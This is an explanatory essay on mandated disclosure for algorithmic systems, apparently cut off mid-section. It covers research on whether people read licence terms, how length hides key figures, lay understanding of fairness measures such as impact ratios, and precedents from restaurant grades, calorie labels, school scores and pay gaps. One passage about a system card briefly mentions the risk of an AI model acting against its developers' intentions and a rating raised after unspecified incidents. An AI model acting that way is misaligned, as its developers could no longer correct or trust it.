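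The best evidence comes from shoppers who did not know that anyone was interested in whether they read the terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records from a panel of households that had agreed to let a research company log every web page they visited. It covered 66 companies in January 2007 that offered software online and made the licence agreement available without forcing anyone to open it. The panel made 120,545 visits to the companies that sold software, and somebody opened the licence for at least a second in 55 of them, or about one in 2,200. Stricter definitions of a shopper raised the share, but never above 0.17%. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, and the average licence had 2,277 words. The published version, which covered 90 companies, also found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence.

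Reported reading rates are much higher in surveys. Bakos and colleagues cite one in which 4% of law students said they generally read online contracts, and another in which 60% of students said they at least skimmed contracts or read parts of them. A designer who asks people whether they would read a disclosure will overestimate readership by a factor of ten or more.

These results suggest how much text a designer can expect people to read. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 120 words in 29 seconds and about 300 in 73 seconds. A tenant who has just lost a home will probably try harder than someone installing a photo editor. Still, putting the most important figure after the first 120 words would be rash, particularly because time on task has predicted who spots a bias.

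### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Many economists and lawyers think it doesn't matter that most people skip the terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a small group of careful buyers can protect everyone. Careful buyers avoid sellers with bad terms, and since a seller can't tell who is careful, it has to offer everyone decent terms to keep the careful buyers. American courts have accepted versions of this argument. In one case a judge enforced a licence hidden inside a software box, reasoning that competition between vendors protects consumers.

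How many careful buyers does this take? Bakos and colleagues compare the seller's profit under good and bad terms. In the simplest case, everyone who reads good terms buys, everyone who reads bad terms leaves, and people who don't read buy regardless. Good terms then pay off for the seller if:

share of readers ≥ extra cost of good terms per sale ÷ profit per sale with bad terms

Suppose a program sells for $50 and costs almost nothing to copy, and good terms would cost the seller $10 per copy. Good and bad terms are then equally profitable if 20% of shoppers (10 ÷ 50) read the terms and refuse bad ones. With 100 shoppers, bad terms bring in 80 sales at $50 and good terms bring in 100 sales at a net $40, which is $4,000 either way. If only half the readers would refuse bad terms, 40% of shoppers must read before good terms are worth offering.

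The figure of 20% is roughly realistic. Bakos and colleagues used technical support as their example of a good term, and estimated that a year of it cost about a fifth of the product's price. They observed about 0.1% of shoppers reading the terms, when about 200 times as many would be needed. At that rate, the seller of the $50 program would offer only improvements that cost less than five cents. Shoppers rarely got the information elsewhere either. In almost 150,000 visits to software companies, the researchers found only three shoppers who had looked at information about licence terms on the review and technology sites the study covered.

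This rules out only one mechanism in one market, and Bakos and colleagues don't claim more. A company may still behave well to protect its reputation. Something does seem to restrain software sellers. An earlier study of 647 licences found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, though not all fell to the legal minimum.

The argument depends on more than the number of careful readers, and its other conditions hold poorly for machine-learning disclosures. Careful readers must have an alternative, and the housing tenant has none. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but an employer with 200 applicants for one post loses little when two of them read its audit and withdraw.

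The seller must also be unable to treat readers differently from everyone else. But an agency can easily treat the tenant differently when she complains, by reviewing her case by hand and finding her a flat without changing the system.

Finally, readers must want the same things as non-readers. In the browsing data, older and richer people were more likely to open a licence. If the same kinds of people read audits, they may not belong to the group treated worse, and they could be content with the system.

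Publicity, unlike lost sales, doesn't require a fifth of all customers to read. One reader with an audience can be enough.

### How volume hides what matters

An organisation can make the reader's task harder by publishing more. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, distinguish two ways this happens. Inadvertent opacity arises when an organisation releases so much that important information unintentionally gets lost. In strategic opacity, an organisation that has to disclose something unwelcome deliberately surrounds it with so much trivial material that readers give up or get distracted before they reach it.

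The reader needs only seconds to read the four numbers behind an impact ratio. But if the agency puts them at the end of a 10,000-word report with no index, she may have to read for 40 minutes to find them. The agency could still truthfully tell a court that it had published everything she needs.

Poor organisation can hinder readers as much as length. Stohl and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics kept one of its three catalogues in the order the books had arrived. Every book in it was available, but readers had to go through the list title by title.

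The June system card shows how hard it can be to infer a company's motive from the length of a document. The card takes six hours to read. Its results on a standard test for social bias begin on page 83 and take up about two pages, or two minutes of reading. To find them, a lay reader would have to recognise "Bias Benchmark for Question Answering" in a seven-page table of contents. But biologists, security researchers and regulators need other parts of the card, so the company has good reasons for making it this long.

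Stohl and colleagues offer a theory and did not measure how often organisations bury information on purpose. Punishing an organisation for this would require evidence of intent, such as an internal memo or a clear two-page version that only managers received. A designer of disclosure rules does not need that evidence, because a rule specifying where the key figures must appear and how much text may come before them prevents both deliberate and accidental opacity.

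### Summaries, layers and standard formats

The obvious remedy is a short summary at the front. Anthropic's is about 800 words and takes three minutes to read, compared with six hours for the full document. But someone who reads only the summary loses detail, and so can't check the discloser's choice of what to include. For example, the only information on bias in the summary is that the new models perform similarly to the company's previous ones, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't know how those performed.

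A summary can also be wrong. For 16 days, Anthropic's summary gave the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk of harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low". The company corrected the summary, which had overstated its own assessment of the risk, on 25 June. When Anthropic later moved a successor model from "very low" to "low", it gave recent incidents as the reason. Anyone who had read only the first summary would have missed the change, because that summary already said "low". AI assistants can now write a summary on request, but the reader then depends on the assistant's selection instead of the company's.

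Layered disclosure puts a brief message first and links it to fuller versions, like the two tiers that the BritainThinks participants designed. Readers can stop when they have had enough, but almost everyone stops at the first layer. The software licences were in effect a second layer, open to anyone who clicked, and only about one shopper in 1,000 did. If disclosers choose what goes in each layer, they can satisfy the rules by putting their good intentions first and linking to their impact ratios. The ratios therefore belong in the first layer, along with the number of people in each group.

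A standard format fixes the content and order of every disclosure, so people have to learn the layout only once and can compare disclosers. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of the American law that standardised how lenders state interest rates. The share of families who could estimate their own rate accurately rose from 14% to 21%. Most families still could not, even though the task involved only a single number about their own loans.

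Standard formats also allow software to read policies for users. McDonald and Cranor describe P3P, a system in which websites coded their privacy policies so that browsers could show users whether a policy met their preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but most users never became familiar with it. A fixed format also leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee. For example, a form with boxes only for sex and ethnicity will not show that a system rejects disabled applicants.

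The three remedies work best together. The tenant's letter can contain the short notice, and the register entry can give more detail, starting with the group figures in a standard table and linking to the technical report.

### The total that no lawmaker counts

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish "overload", which is too much information in one disclosure, from "accumulation", which is too many disclosures in one life. They think that shorter texts and better layouts reduce overload but do little about accumulation, because each lawmaker considers one issue at a time and asks whether people could manage one more form. People usually could, but they also have all the other forms to read and other things they want to do.

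In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare attention to common land that every lawmaker uses and nobody looks after. Their best example is a mortgage form from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the bureau tested carefully and which did well in the laboratory. But real borrowers receive it at the closing meeting among at least 50 forms, in a stack that can easily exceed a hundred pages. No single agency has the authority to reduce the stack.

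Each lawmaker sets the number of notices in the formula to one, when the true number is much larger. Suppose a person will spend ten minutes a week on official notices, and each takes two minutes to read. She can read five. If a sixth arrives and she reads it, she has to skip one of the others, which may have been more useful. The effect of a notice therefore includes the loss of whatever it displaces, and testing the notice alone cannot measure that loss.

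Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that mandated disclosure "does not work" and "cannot be fixed", and that lawmakers could abandon it without losing anything. This is harsher than their 2010 paper, which found that disclosure fails regularly "though not inevitably". In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb finds the critique important but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and would rather test which disclosures work. In *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of replies in The Regulatory Review, Lauren Willis argues that the deeper problem is the law, which lets firms use disclosure to bind consumers to terms they would not expect.

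Bubb's position is stronger, at least for machine-learning systems. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it improves the decisions of the people who receive it, and a register of public algorithms has other purposes. The register also takes none of the tenant's attention until she looks for it, and she gives up no rights by ignoring it, provided the agency doesn't treat publication as her consent.

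The accumulation problem applies equally to notices people did not request, including the one in her letter. Before adding it, the agency should count the words in everything else it sends in the same envelope. Twelve pages on appeals, data protection and parking would be about 5,000 words and take about 20 minutes to read, so the eight-second notice would have to go on the first page. The agency might also ask which of the other eleven pages it could stop sending.

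## Testing whether readers understand fairness figures

Once the tenant has found the register entry and set aside time to read it, she has to interpret the figures. This can be hard even when the arithmetic is easy, because reasonable measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

### How one tool can look fair and unfair

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Fifty applicants from group A and 20 from group B are qualified. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group.

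| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 16 |
| Everyone selected | 50 | 32 |

The selection rates are 50% and 32%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. A reader who knows that 0.8 is a common legal benchmark in the United States would probably suspect discrimination.

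But the impact ratio compares only one thing. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) defines several other measures, and the tool does well on some and badly on others.

| Measure | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 32% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
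| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | Both equal opportunity and predictive equality | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Outcome test | Share of selected people who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

Equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds are error-rate measures, which compare how often the tool makes mistakes in each group. It makes a false negative when it rejects a qualified person, and a false positive when it selects an unqualified one. The false negative rate and the false positive rate are both 20% in each group.

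A reader could call this tool fair because a qualified person has the same chance in either group, and group B gets fewer jobs only because fewer of its applicants are qualified. Another reader could call it unfair because somebody had to decide who counts as qualified. If the employer relied on ratings from previous managers who underrated people from group B, the equal error rates would hide their bias. Someone who looked only at the outcome test might even conclude that the tool favours group B, since half of the people it selects from that group are unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A.

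No adjustment to the tool would satisfy all of these readers. A group's selection rate depends on three numbers:

selection rate = (q × t) + ((1 − q) × f)

In this formula, q is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the share of qualified people selected and f is the share of unqualified people selected. The selection rate is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50 for group A and (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32 for group B. If t and f are the same in both groups but q differs, the selection rates can match only when t equals f, which means that being qualified doesn't affect a person's chance of being selected. To select 50 people from group B, the employer would have to accept at least 30 unqualified people, or 37.5% of the unqualified applicants in that group, compared with 20% in group A.

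So a discloser that publishes a single measure has taken a position on what fairness means, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the counts in the first table, along with the definition of "qualified", would let readers check the other measures. But many disclosers can't do this, because an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It can always count the people it selected, which may be one reason impact ratios are so common.

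### The 2019 and 2020 surveys

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) report an early test of whether lay people understand such measures. In August 2019 they surveyed 147 people in the United States, recruited to roughly match the population in ethnicity and education. Each participant read about a decision, such as whom to hire, and a fairness "rule" that stated demographic parity in ordinary language, with two examples.

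Participants then answered nine questions, nearly always with the rule still in front of them. In one, they had to work out how many of 200 female applicants should get offers if 10 of 100 male applicants did. The answer is 20. Another question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants might all belong to one group.

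Participants averaged 6.2 out of 9 on questions about demographic parity, the measure that the researchers considered simplest. Two questions had four options and the other seven had two, so someone who guessed every answer would average 4. Participants therefore earned 2.2 of the 5 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 44%.

The second survey, in early 2020, randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules. One expressed demographic parity, one equalized odds, and the other two each dealt with a single kind of error. This time the explanations included pictures. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school, after allowing for which rule they saw. If a register's readers are closer to the less educated group, the average score from a well-educated test panel will overstate how well they understand.

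The hardest rule concerned false negatives. It required a company to turn down qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. People who saw it scored 11 points lower than those who saw demographic parity, and several said they could not understand why a company would turn down qualified candidates. The result is somewhat shaky because the researchers had to discard questions that didn't fit with the rest, leaving only four of the nine for this rule. A designer might avoid the problem by writing "the tool selected 8 of every 10 qualified people" instead of "the tool rejected 2 of every 10 qualified people". Both contain the same information, but the first doesn't require readers to think about the qualified people who were not selected. Saha and colleagues did not compare these two wordings, so the designer would need to test them.

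Many participants also replaced the rule with their own idea of fairness. In the second survey, half admitted doing so at least partly, although they were instructed to apply only the rule. In the first survey, people who did this scored below 5 on average, not much better than guessing, while those who said they had kept to the rule scored about 7. A reader of the tenant's register entry could make the same mistake by assuming that the word "fair" next to a figure means what she thinks is fair.

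The most worrying finding for organisations that disclose fairness figures is that people who understood the rule less well tended to object to it less. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule had a mean comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Saha and colleagues warn that problems may go uncorrected if the people who understand least are also the least likely to protest. The second survey found the same pattern, but it was very weak, with a correlation of −0.11 between comprehension and liking the rule (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). These results don't justify predicting how any one reader will react, but an agency would also be wrong to take an absence of complaints as a sign that people have understood and accepted its figures.

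### FairAware

The most direct recent evidence comes from Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-recommendation algorithm treats different groups, and tested it on 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. They designed it with help from HR specialists, so it was a serious attempt to make fairness figures readable.

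The researchers invented 10,000 job candidates and deliberately built in disadvantages. Women, for example, had two fewer skills on average than men, as did candidates aged 54 and over. The dashboard showed four measures for each group:

- the impact ratio;
- "group balance", which compares a group's rate of suggestions with the average;
- "consistency", the extent to which similar candidates get the same result;
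- "what-if fairness", which checks whether the result would change if, say, a woman were a man.

It also combined the four into an overall fairness score, with weights that users could change. Traffic-light colours marked good and bad results, and users could point at any measure to see a one-sentence explanation.

Participants completed a single online session of about 71 minutes. They clicked through a nine-minute tutorial and took a comprehension test. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks: naming the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, setting the weights, and looking for possible causes of a bias. Afterwards they took the same test again.

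Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) correctly named the most disadvantaged group. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 71%. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have written "female". The remaining 14 gave wrong answers, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague. The success rate would probably have been higher if the form had offered a list of groups to choose from.

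The median understanding score rose only slightly, from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after them. The change was statistically significant across the whole sample, but it came mainly from the job seekers. Since everyone answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, some of the gain may reflect practice. But participants took the first test after the tutorial, so the comparison leaves out anything they learned from it.

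Neither score predicted who would name the right group, and neither did participants' confidence or how mentally demanding they found the session. Time on task was a significant predictor, and people who took longer were more likely to succeed. But the researchers did not assign anyone to spend more time, so this result does not show that designers should make readers slow down. Careful people may both work slowly and answer well. The successful participants were also younger on average. An experiment that gave randomly chosen readers extra time would test whether time itself helps.

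Verheyden and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the dashboard, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores. Confidence correlated much more strongly (0.51) with how familiar participants had felt with fairness measures beforehand, and that familiarity was only weakly related to their scores. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers on the test or at naming the group, so a professional audience would not have solved the problem.

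The answers about the impact ratio are the most useful for anyone designing a register, because governments and companies publish this figure. After using the dashboard, 43 of the 70 participants picked the correct meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, which is that the disadvantaged group gets suggestions at 75% of the privileged group's rate. But when participants had to explain the ratio in their own words, only 28 earned full marks and 30 earned none. Sixteen of the 43 who had picked the right answer got no marks for their explanation, even though they could still see the multiple-choice question and could have copied from it.

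Specialists can also get the direction of a ratio wrong. Verheyden and colleagues define the ratio so that low values indicate discrimination, yet their discussion calls a high ratio a sign of unfairness. A disclosure should therefore state the direction in words, such as "1 means equal rates; the further below 1, the larger the gap".

The study has several limitations. Participants were young, with mean ages of about 34 and 27, used the dashboard only once, and had no stake in the results, which concerned imaginary candidates. The test was new, and nobody has established what counts as a good score. About 72% of the marks involved the overall fairness score, a feature most disclosures don't have. The low medians therefore show that people struggled with FairAware as a whole, and people might do better with a plain table of approvals than these scores suggest.

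A smaller study had much better results. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, held individual sessions with 18 people who had no training in AI. A researcher explained eight fairness measures using illustrated cards, then helped participants build their own ways of assessing a credit-rating model. Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test at the end. The test was multiple choice, which probably accounts for part of the difference from FairAware, but participants also had a researcher beside them for about 95 minutes. Lay people can evidently learn this material, but a discloser has to find out whether they learn it from a page they read alone.

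### When people can predict a complex algorithm

Good design can make people much better at predicting what an algorithm will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking posts on a social media feed. Each participant saw political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, found out after each attempt whether they were right, and then made more predictions without feedback.

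The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. People think of likes, but not of counting commas.
- **Compact:** people can grasp the ranking as one idea. "Engagement" can cover likes, replies and views, but a mixture of engagement, toxicity and factual tone has no obvious name.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea much as a person would. One that aims to promote caring posts but often misjudges them fails this condition.

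People predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it failed at least one. Random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met the conditions and at most 61.6% for every one that did not.

The technical complexity of an algorithm mattered surprisingly little. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, even though it came from a large language model whose calculations nobody could follow, but did poorly with a simple ranking by the proportion of punctuation marks that were commas. This is encouraging for disclosers whose systems are too complicated to explain in full, and it gives them a way to check a short description before publishing it. The tenant reads in her letter that a program ranked her application by "housing need", a single, familiar idea. But if the program gives most weight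 to years on the waiting list and she assumes that overcrowding matters most, the description isn't aligned and she will make bad predictions from it.

But people can predict what an algorithm will do without understanding it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm's rule closely or exactly. Some made accurate predictions from a wrong theory because the feature they had noticed tended to occur together with the one the algorithm used. For example, people who thought a ranking by likes was based on replies or views did well, since popular posts have plenty of all three. In housing, a tenant might correctly predict that the program will rank applicants from her neighbourhood low, but not know what to complain about because she can't tell whether it uses the neighbourhood, income or something closely related to race.

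Popowski and colleagues also compared posts the algorithm had ranked very high with posts it had ranked very low. Disputed decisions are more often close to the cut-off, where prediction is harder. They studied only political posts on social media, so the results may not carry over to hiring or housing. Even if they do, an algorithm that people can predict perfectly could still be unfair.

### Spotting, explaining and judging

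"Understanding" a fairness figure can mean any of three abilities, and the evidence for them is uneven. Readers can spot a disparity if they see that the tool selects group B less often. They can explain it if they can say what 0.64 measures and what might have produced it, including the different numbers of qualified applicants. They can judge it if they can decide whether the gap is justified.

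The evidence suggests that many lay readers can spot a disparity when the display highlights it. FairAware coloured the worst results and listed the groups with the greatest bias on its main page, and 60% of participants named the right group. Participants' understanding didn't predict whether they succeeded, so some of them were probably relying on the colours. That may be enough for a tenant who only wants to know whether to ask for a review. It would not help her if the agency replied that the gap reflects a difference in housing need, because she would have to explain what the figure does and doesn't take into account.

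Far fewer people can explain a disparity without help. Only 40% of FairAware's users could fully explain the impact ratio after more than an hour with the study. Finding the cause of a disparity is harder still. The dashboard had a separate page showing how characteristics such as age and work experience related to one another, but only ten of the 70 participants used it for its intended task.

Judging fairness is different because there is no answer key. Luo and colleagues, whose definitions appear in the table of measures above, asked 26 lay people how they would assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. Given nearly two hours and a researcher to answer questions, participants gave coherent reasons. Twenty chose different measures for different characteristics. One wanted the result to stay the same if an applicant's age changed, but wanted foreign workers, both qualified and unqualified,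 to have the same chances as their local counterparts. Participants were also strict, typically tolerating gaps of 3% to 6%, while the American benchmark allows 20%.

None of the 26 chose demographic parity, the measure closest to the impact ratio. Yet Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, had concluded from online experiments that demographic parity best matched what people consider fair. The two studies used different methods and asked about different decisions, so neither result refutes the other. But given both results, a discloser can't easily defend its choice of measure by claiming that the public prefers it. Neither study shows that a person reading alone can judge whether a particular gap is justified. A disclosure can help readers do this by giving the discloser's reasons for the gap and the evidence behind them, so that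 readers have something specific to dispute.

### Why clarity ratings are not enough

Organisations often test a document by asking readers whether it was clear. This is cheap and finds badly worded sentences, but the answers are unreliable evidence of understanding. In FairAware, the people who felt confident were mainly those who already found the subject familiar. In Saha and colleagues' first survey, confidence in applying the rule correlated moderately with comprehension (0.39), but in the larger second survey there was no relationship.

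Asking readers which parts helped them is not a much better test of understanding. The 28 FairAware users who named the page of explanations as one of the most helpful scored 45.0% on average, compared with 45.3% for everyone else. Seven people considered the page about causes the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for the relevant task.

People's opinion of a system can also depend on what they expected it to do. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a program that estimates the emotion in a piece of writing. Highlighting the words behind each estimate made some users think the program was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. It reassured people who were puzzled by the results, but people who already had a theory of how the program worked began to notice its flaws. A reader who gives a disclosure a low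 rating may therefore have understood it well.

### Writing the questions and setting the pass marks

A better test has readers use the figures. The questions below are for a disclosure that reports the impact ratio of 0.64 from the worked example and the number of applicants and selections in each group. The pass marks are illustrative, and a discloser should adjust them to the harm a misunderstanding would cause.

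| Ability | Question | Correct answer | Readers who must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Which group does the tool select less often? | Group B | 80% |
| Explaining the figure | Next year the tool selects 25 of 100 people from group A, and the ratio stays the same. How many of 100 does it select from group B? | 16 | 60% |
| Explaining the figure | How would you explain 0.64 to a friend? | Group B's selection rate is 64% of group A's | 60% |
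| Explaining the cause | Can you tell from these figures whether the tool rejects qualified people from group B more often than qualified people from group A? | No | 60% |
| Judging | What else would you want to know before deciding whether the gap is justified? | Any relevant fact, such as who counts as qualified | 50% |

The question about judging tests whether readers know what information is missing, and answers earn no marks for reaching a particular verdict. Two people should score the written answers separately against a list of acceptable points agreed in advance, as the FairAware researchers did for a sample of their answers. Multiple-choice questions need an "I don't know" option, though some readers will still guess. In FairAware's first test, four people wrote that they didn't know what an impact ratio was, but only one of them had chosen "I don't know" a moment earlier.

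The discloser can allow for guessing with a simple correction:

corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) ÷ (1 − share expected from guessing)

If 70% of readers answer a yes-or-no question correctly, the score corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 40%. A pass mark of 60% for the question about qualified people should therefore apply to the corrected score, which would require 80% of readers to answer correctly.

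Half of the participants, chosen at random, should see a version in which the groups have nearly equal selection rates. Otherwise, a reader who assumes that every algorithm discriminates would pass the question about spotting a disparity without looking at the figures. Both versions need to include "about the same" as an answer to that question.

Participants should include people whom the system's decisions affect, and enough people without a degree for the tester to report their results separately. They should read the disclosure alone, with no tutorial, and keep it in front of them while they answer, as they could at home. The tester should let them stop reading whenever they like and record how long they took. But they will probably still try harder than ordinary readers, because they know that questions are coming. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the disclosure won't work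 in practice, while a pass is weaker evidence that it will.

If 80 of 100 tested readers answer correctly, the true share of readers who understand could easily be below 80%. A discloser that needs to be confident of reaching 80% must test more people or require a better result, such as 88 correct answers out of 100.

The discloser should set the pass marks in writing before it sees any results, and preferably publish them or give them to a regulator. Otherwise, an agency that has spent a year on a dashboard and finds that 60% of readers can spot the disadvantaged group has a strong incentive to decide that 60% is good enough. By the marks in the table, FairAware would have failed on spotting the disadvantaged group (60%, against a pass mark of 80%) and on explaining the ratio (40%, against a pass mark of 60%).

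Asking readers how sure they are of each answer is still useful, as long as their confidence doesn't count towards the pass mark. The agency should look first at wrong answers that readers are sure of, because those readers have no reason to look anything up. If many of them wrongly think group B is favoured, for example, the agency should rewrite the sentence that gives the direction of the ratio and test it on new participants, since the original ones have seen the questions. If readers keep passing on spotting but failing on explaining, the agency can publish the disclosure for spotting and have experts interpret the rest.

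## Predicting action from earlier disclosure rules on food, schools and pay

A reader who correctly spots that a tool selects group B less often may still do nothing about it. Machine-learning disclosures are too new to provide much evidence on whether people act on them. For restaurant grades, calorie counts, school test scores and pay gaps, economists have compared what people and organisations did with and without the information. Their results give a designer a base rate, meaning how often people or organisations acted in similar past cases.

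The comparison is weakest on motive. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects her own health. An impact ratio describes how a system treats groups, so a reader in the favoured group has no selfish reason to act, and a reader in the other group can't tell whether her own result would have been different. Diners also choose restaurants often enough to get used to looking for the grade, while most people apply for housing only a few times in their lives. For both reasons, the share of people who switch after reading an older disclosure probably overestimates how many would switch after reading a fairness disclosure. It could underestimate how many would protest, because discrimination makes people angry in a way that calorie counts don't.

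### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene inspection result as a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. It also reported that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score before the cards, but that afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B on average.

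The third result, on illness, made the case famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and that the illness result was cited in 61% of the policy debates it identified. The result is also central to the research behind the action cycle.

Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading scheme in Seattle, but found the numbers so erratic that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They wondered why Los Angeles had been so different, so they extended Jin and Leslie's admissions data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

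The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original data began. It appears to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the first grade cards went up. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so when Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by about 40% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles.

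Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the analysis showed much the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles. They also corrected the assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where one was falling and the other rising. When they made that correction and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect of the grades disappeared.

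In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the whole state, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that any such benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, admissions fell about equally everywhere at once, which the outbreak explains much better.

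Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did respond to the grades. It is less clear that kitchens got cleaner, because the illness figures were the main evidence that the higher scores were genuine. Jin and Leslie had noticed a suspicious cluster of scores at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and thought inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare restaurants a B. An auditor who calculates an employer's impact ratio as 0.79, just under the American benchmark of 0.8, might feel a similar temptation.

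### Calorie labels

The evidence on calorie labels is much firmer, and the effect is small. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. For a typical 600-calorie meal, labels led people to select 11 fewer calories (plausible range 6 to 15), a reduction of 1.8%. This estimate comes from 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, and the reviewers rated it as high certainty.

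People may also have eaten 35 fewer calories (5.9%), but the reviewers had little confidence in this figure because most of the studies were short and took place in laboratories. The review's main search ended in August 2021.

An average reduction of 11 calories could come from one diner in 20 choosing a dish with 220 fewer calories while the other 19 ignore the label. A restaurant owner could easily miss a change that small in the sales figures, so the second half of the action cycle might never begin. The labels could still improve public health, since small reductions add up over millions of meals even if no restaurant changes its menu. Fairness disclosures don't have this advantage, because if one job applicant in 20 avoids a biased screening tool, the other 19 still face the same bias.

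### School test scores in Charlotte

The Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina gave parents choosing a school a guide of about 100 pages. Each school described its own strengths in the guide but did not have to include its test scores. The scores were on the district's website, but parents had to look up one school at a time.

In July 2004, to comply with a federal law, the district sent a new school choice form to families at 16 schools that had repeatedly missed their academic targets. The form came with a three-page list of the share of pupils at each school who had reached the expected standard. Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, compared these families' choices with their choices that spring. The share choosing a different school rose by 5.1 percentage points, from 11% to about 16%. Parents who asked to move in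 July chose schools with average scores about half a standard deviation higher than those of their spring choices, a large difference.

Along with the list, the mailing told parents that their current school had failed. Because both changed at once, Hastings and Weinstein ran an experiment in 2006, randomly selecting schools whose pupils would take home a one-page sheet of test scores with the choice form. At schools where parents did not already receive the federal list, the share choosing a school other than their guaranteed one rose by about seven percentage points, from 31%.

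Distance limited parents' response. In 2004, parents were more likely to ask for a different school if a high-scoring one was near their home, and those who asked also chose higher-scoring schools. Hastings and Weinstein did not assign families to neighbourhoods, so families near good schools may have differed in other ways, but a list of excellent schools across the county is of little use to a parent without a car.

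### Gender pay gaps in Britain

Pay gap reporting is the closest precedent for publishing impact ratios, because the published figure itself shows an inequitable result. Every year since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the percentage difference between men's and women's hourly pay, the difference in their bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. The figures appear on the employer's own website and on a government website.

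An employer that fails to publish its gender pay gap can face an unlimited fine, but the law sets no penalty for a large gap. According to the Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023), the aim is to prompt employers to narrow the gap. Like an impact ratio, the figure doesn't show what causes the gap. A gap of 12% could mean that women earn less for the same work, or that men hold most of the senior jobs.

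#### How the gap narrowed

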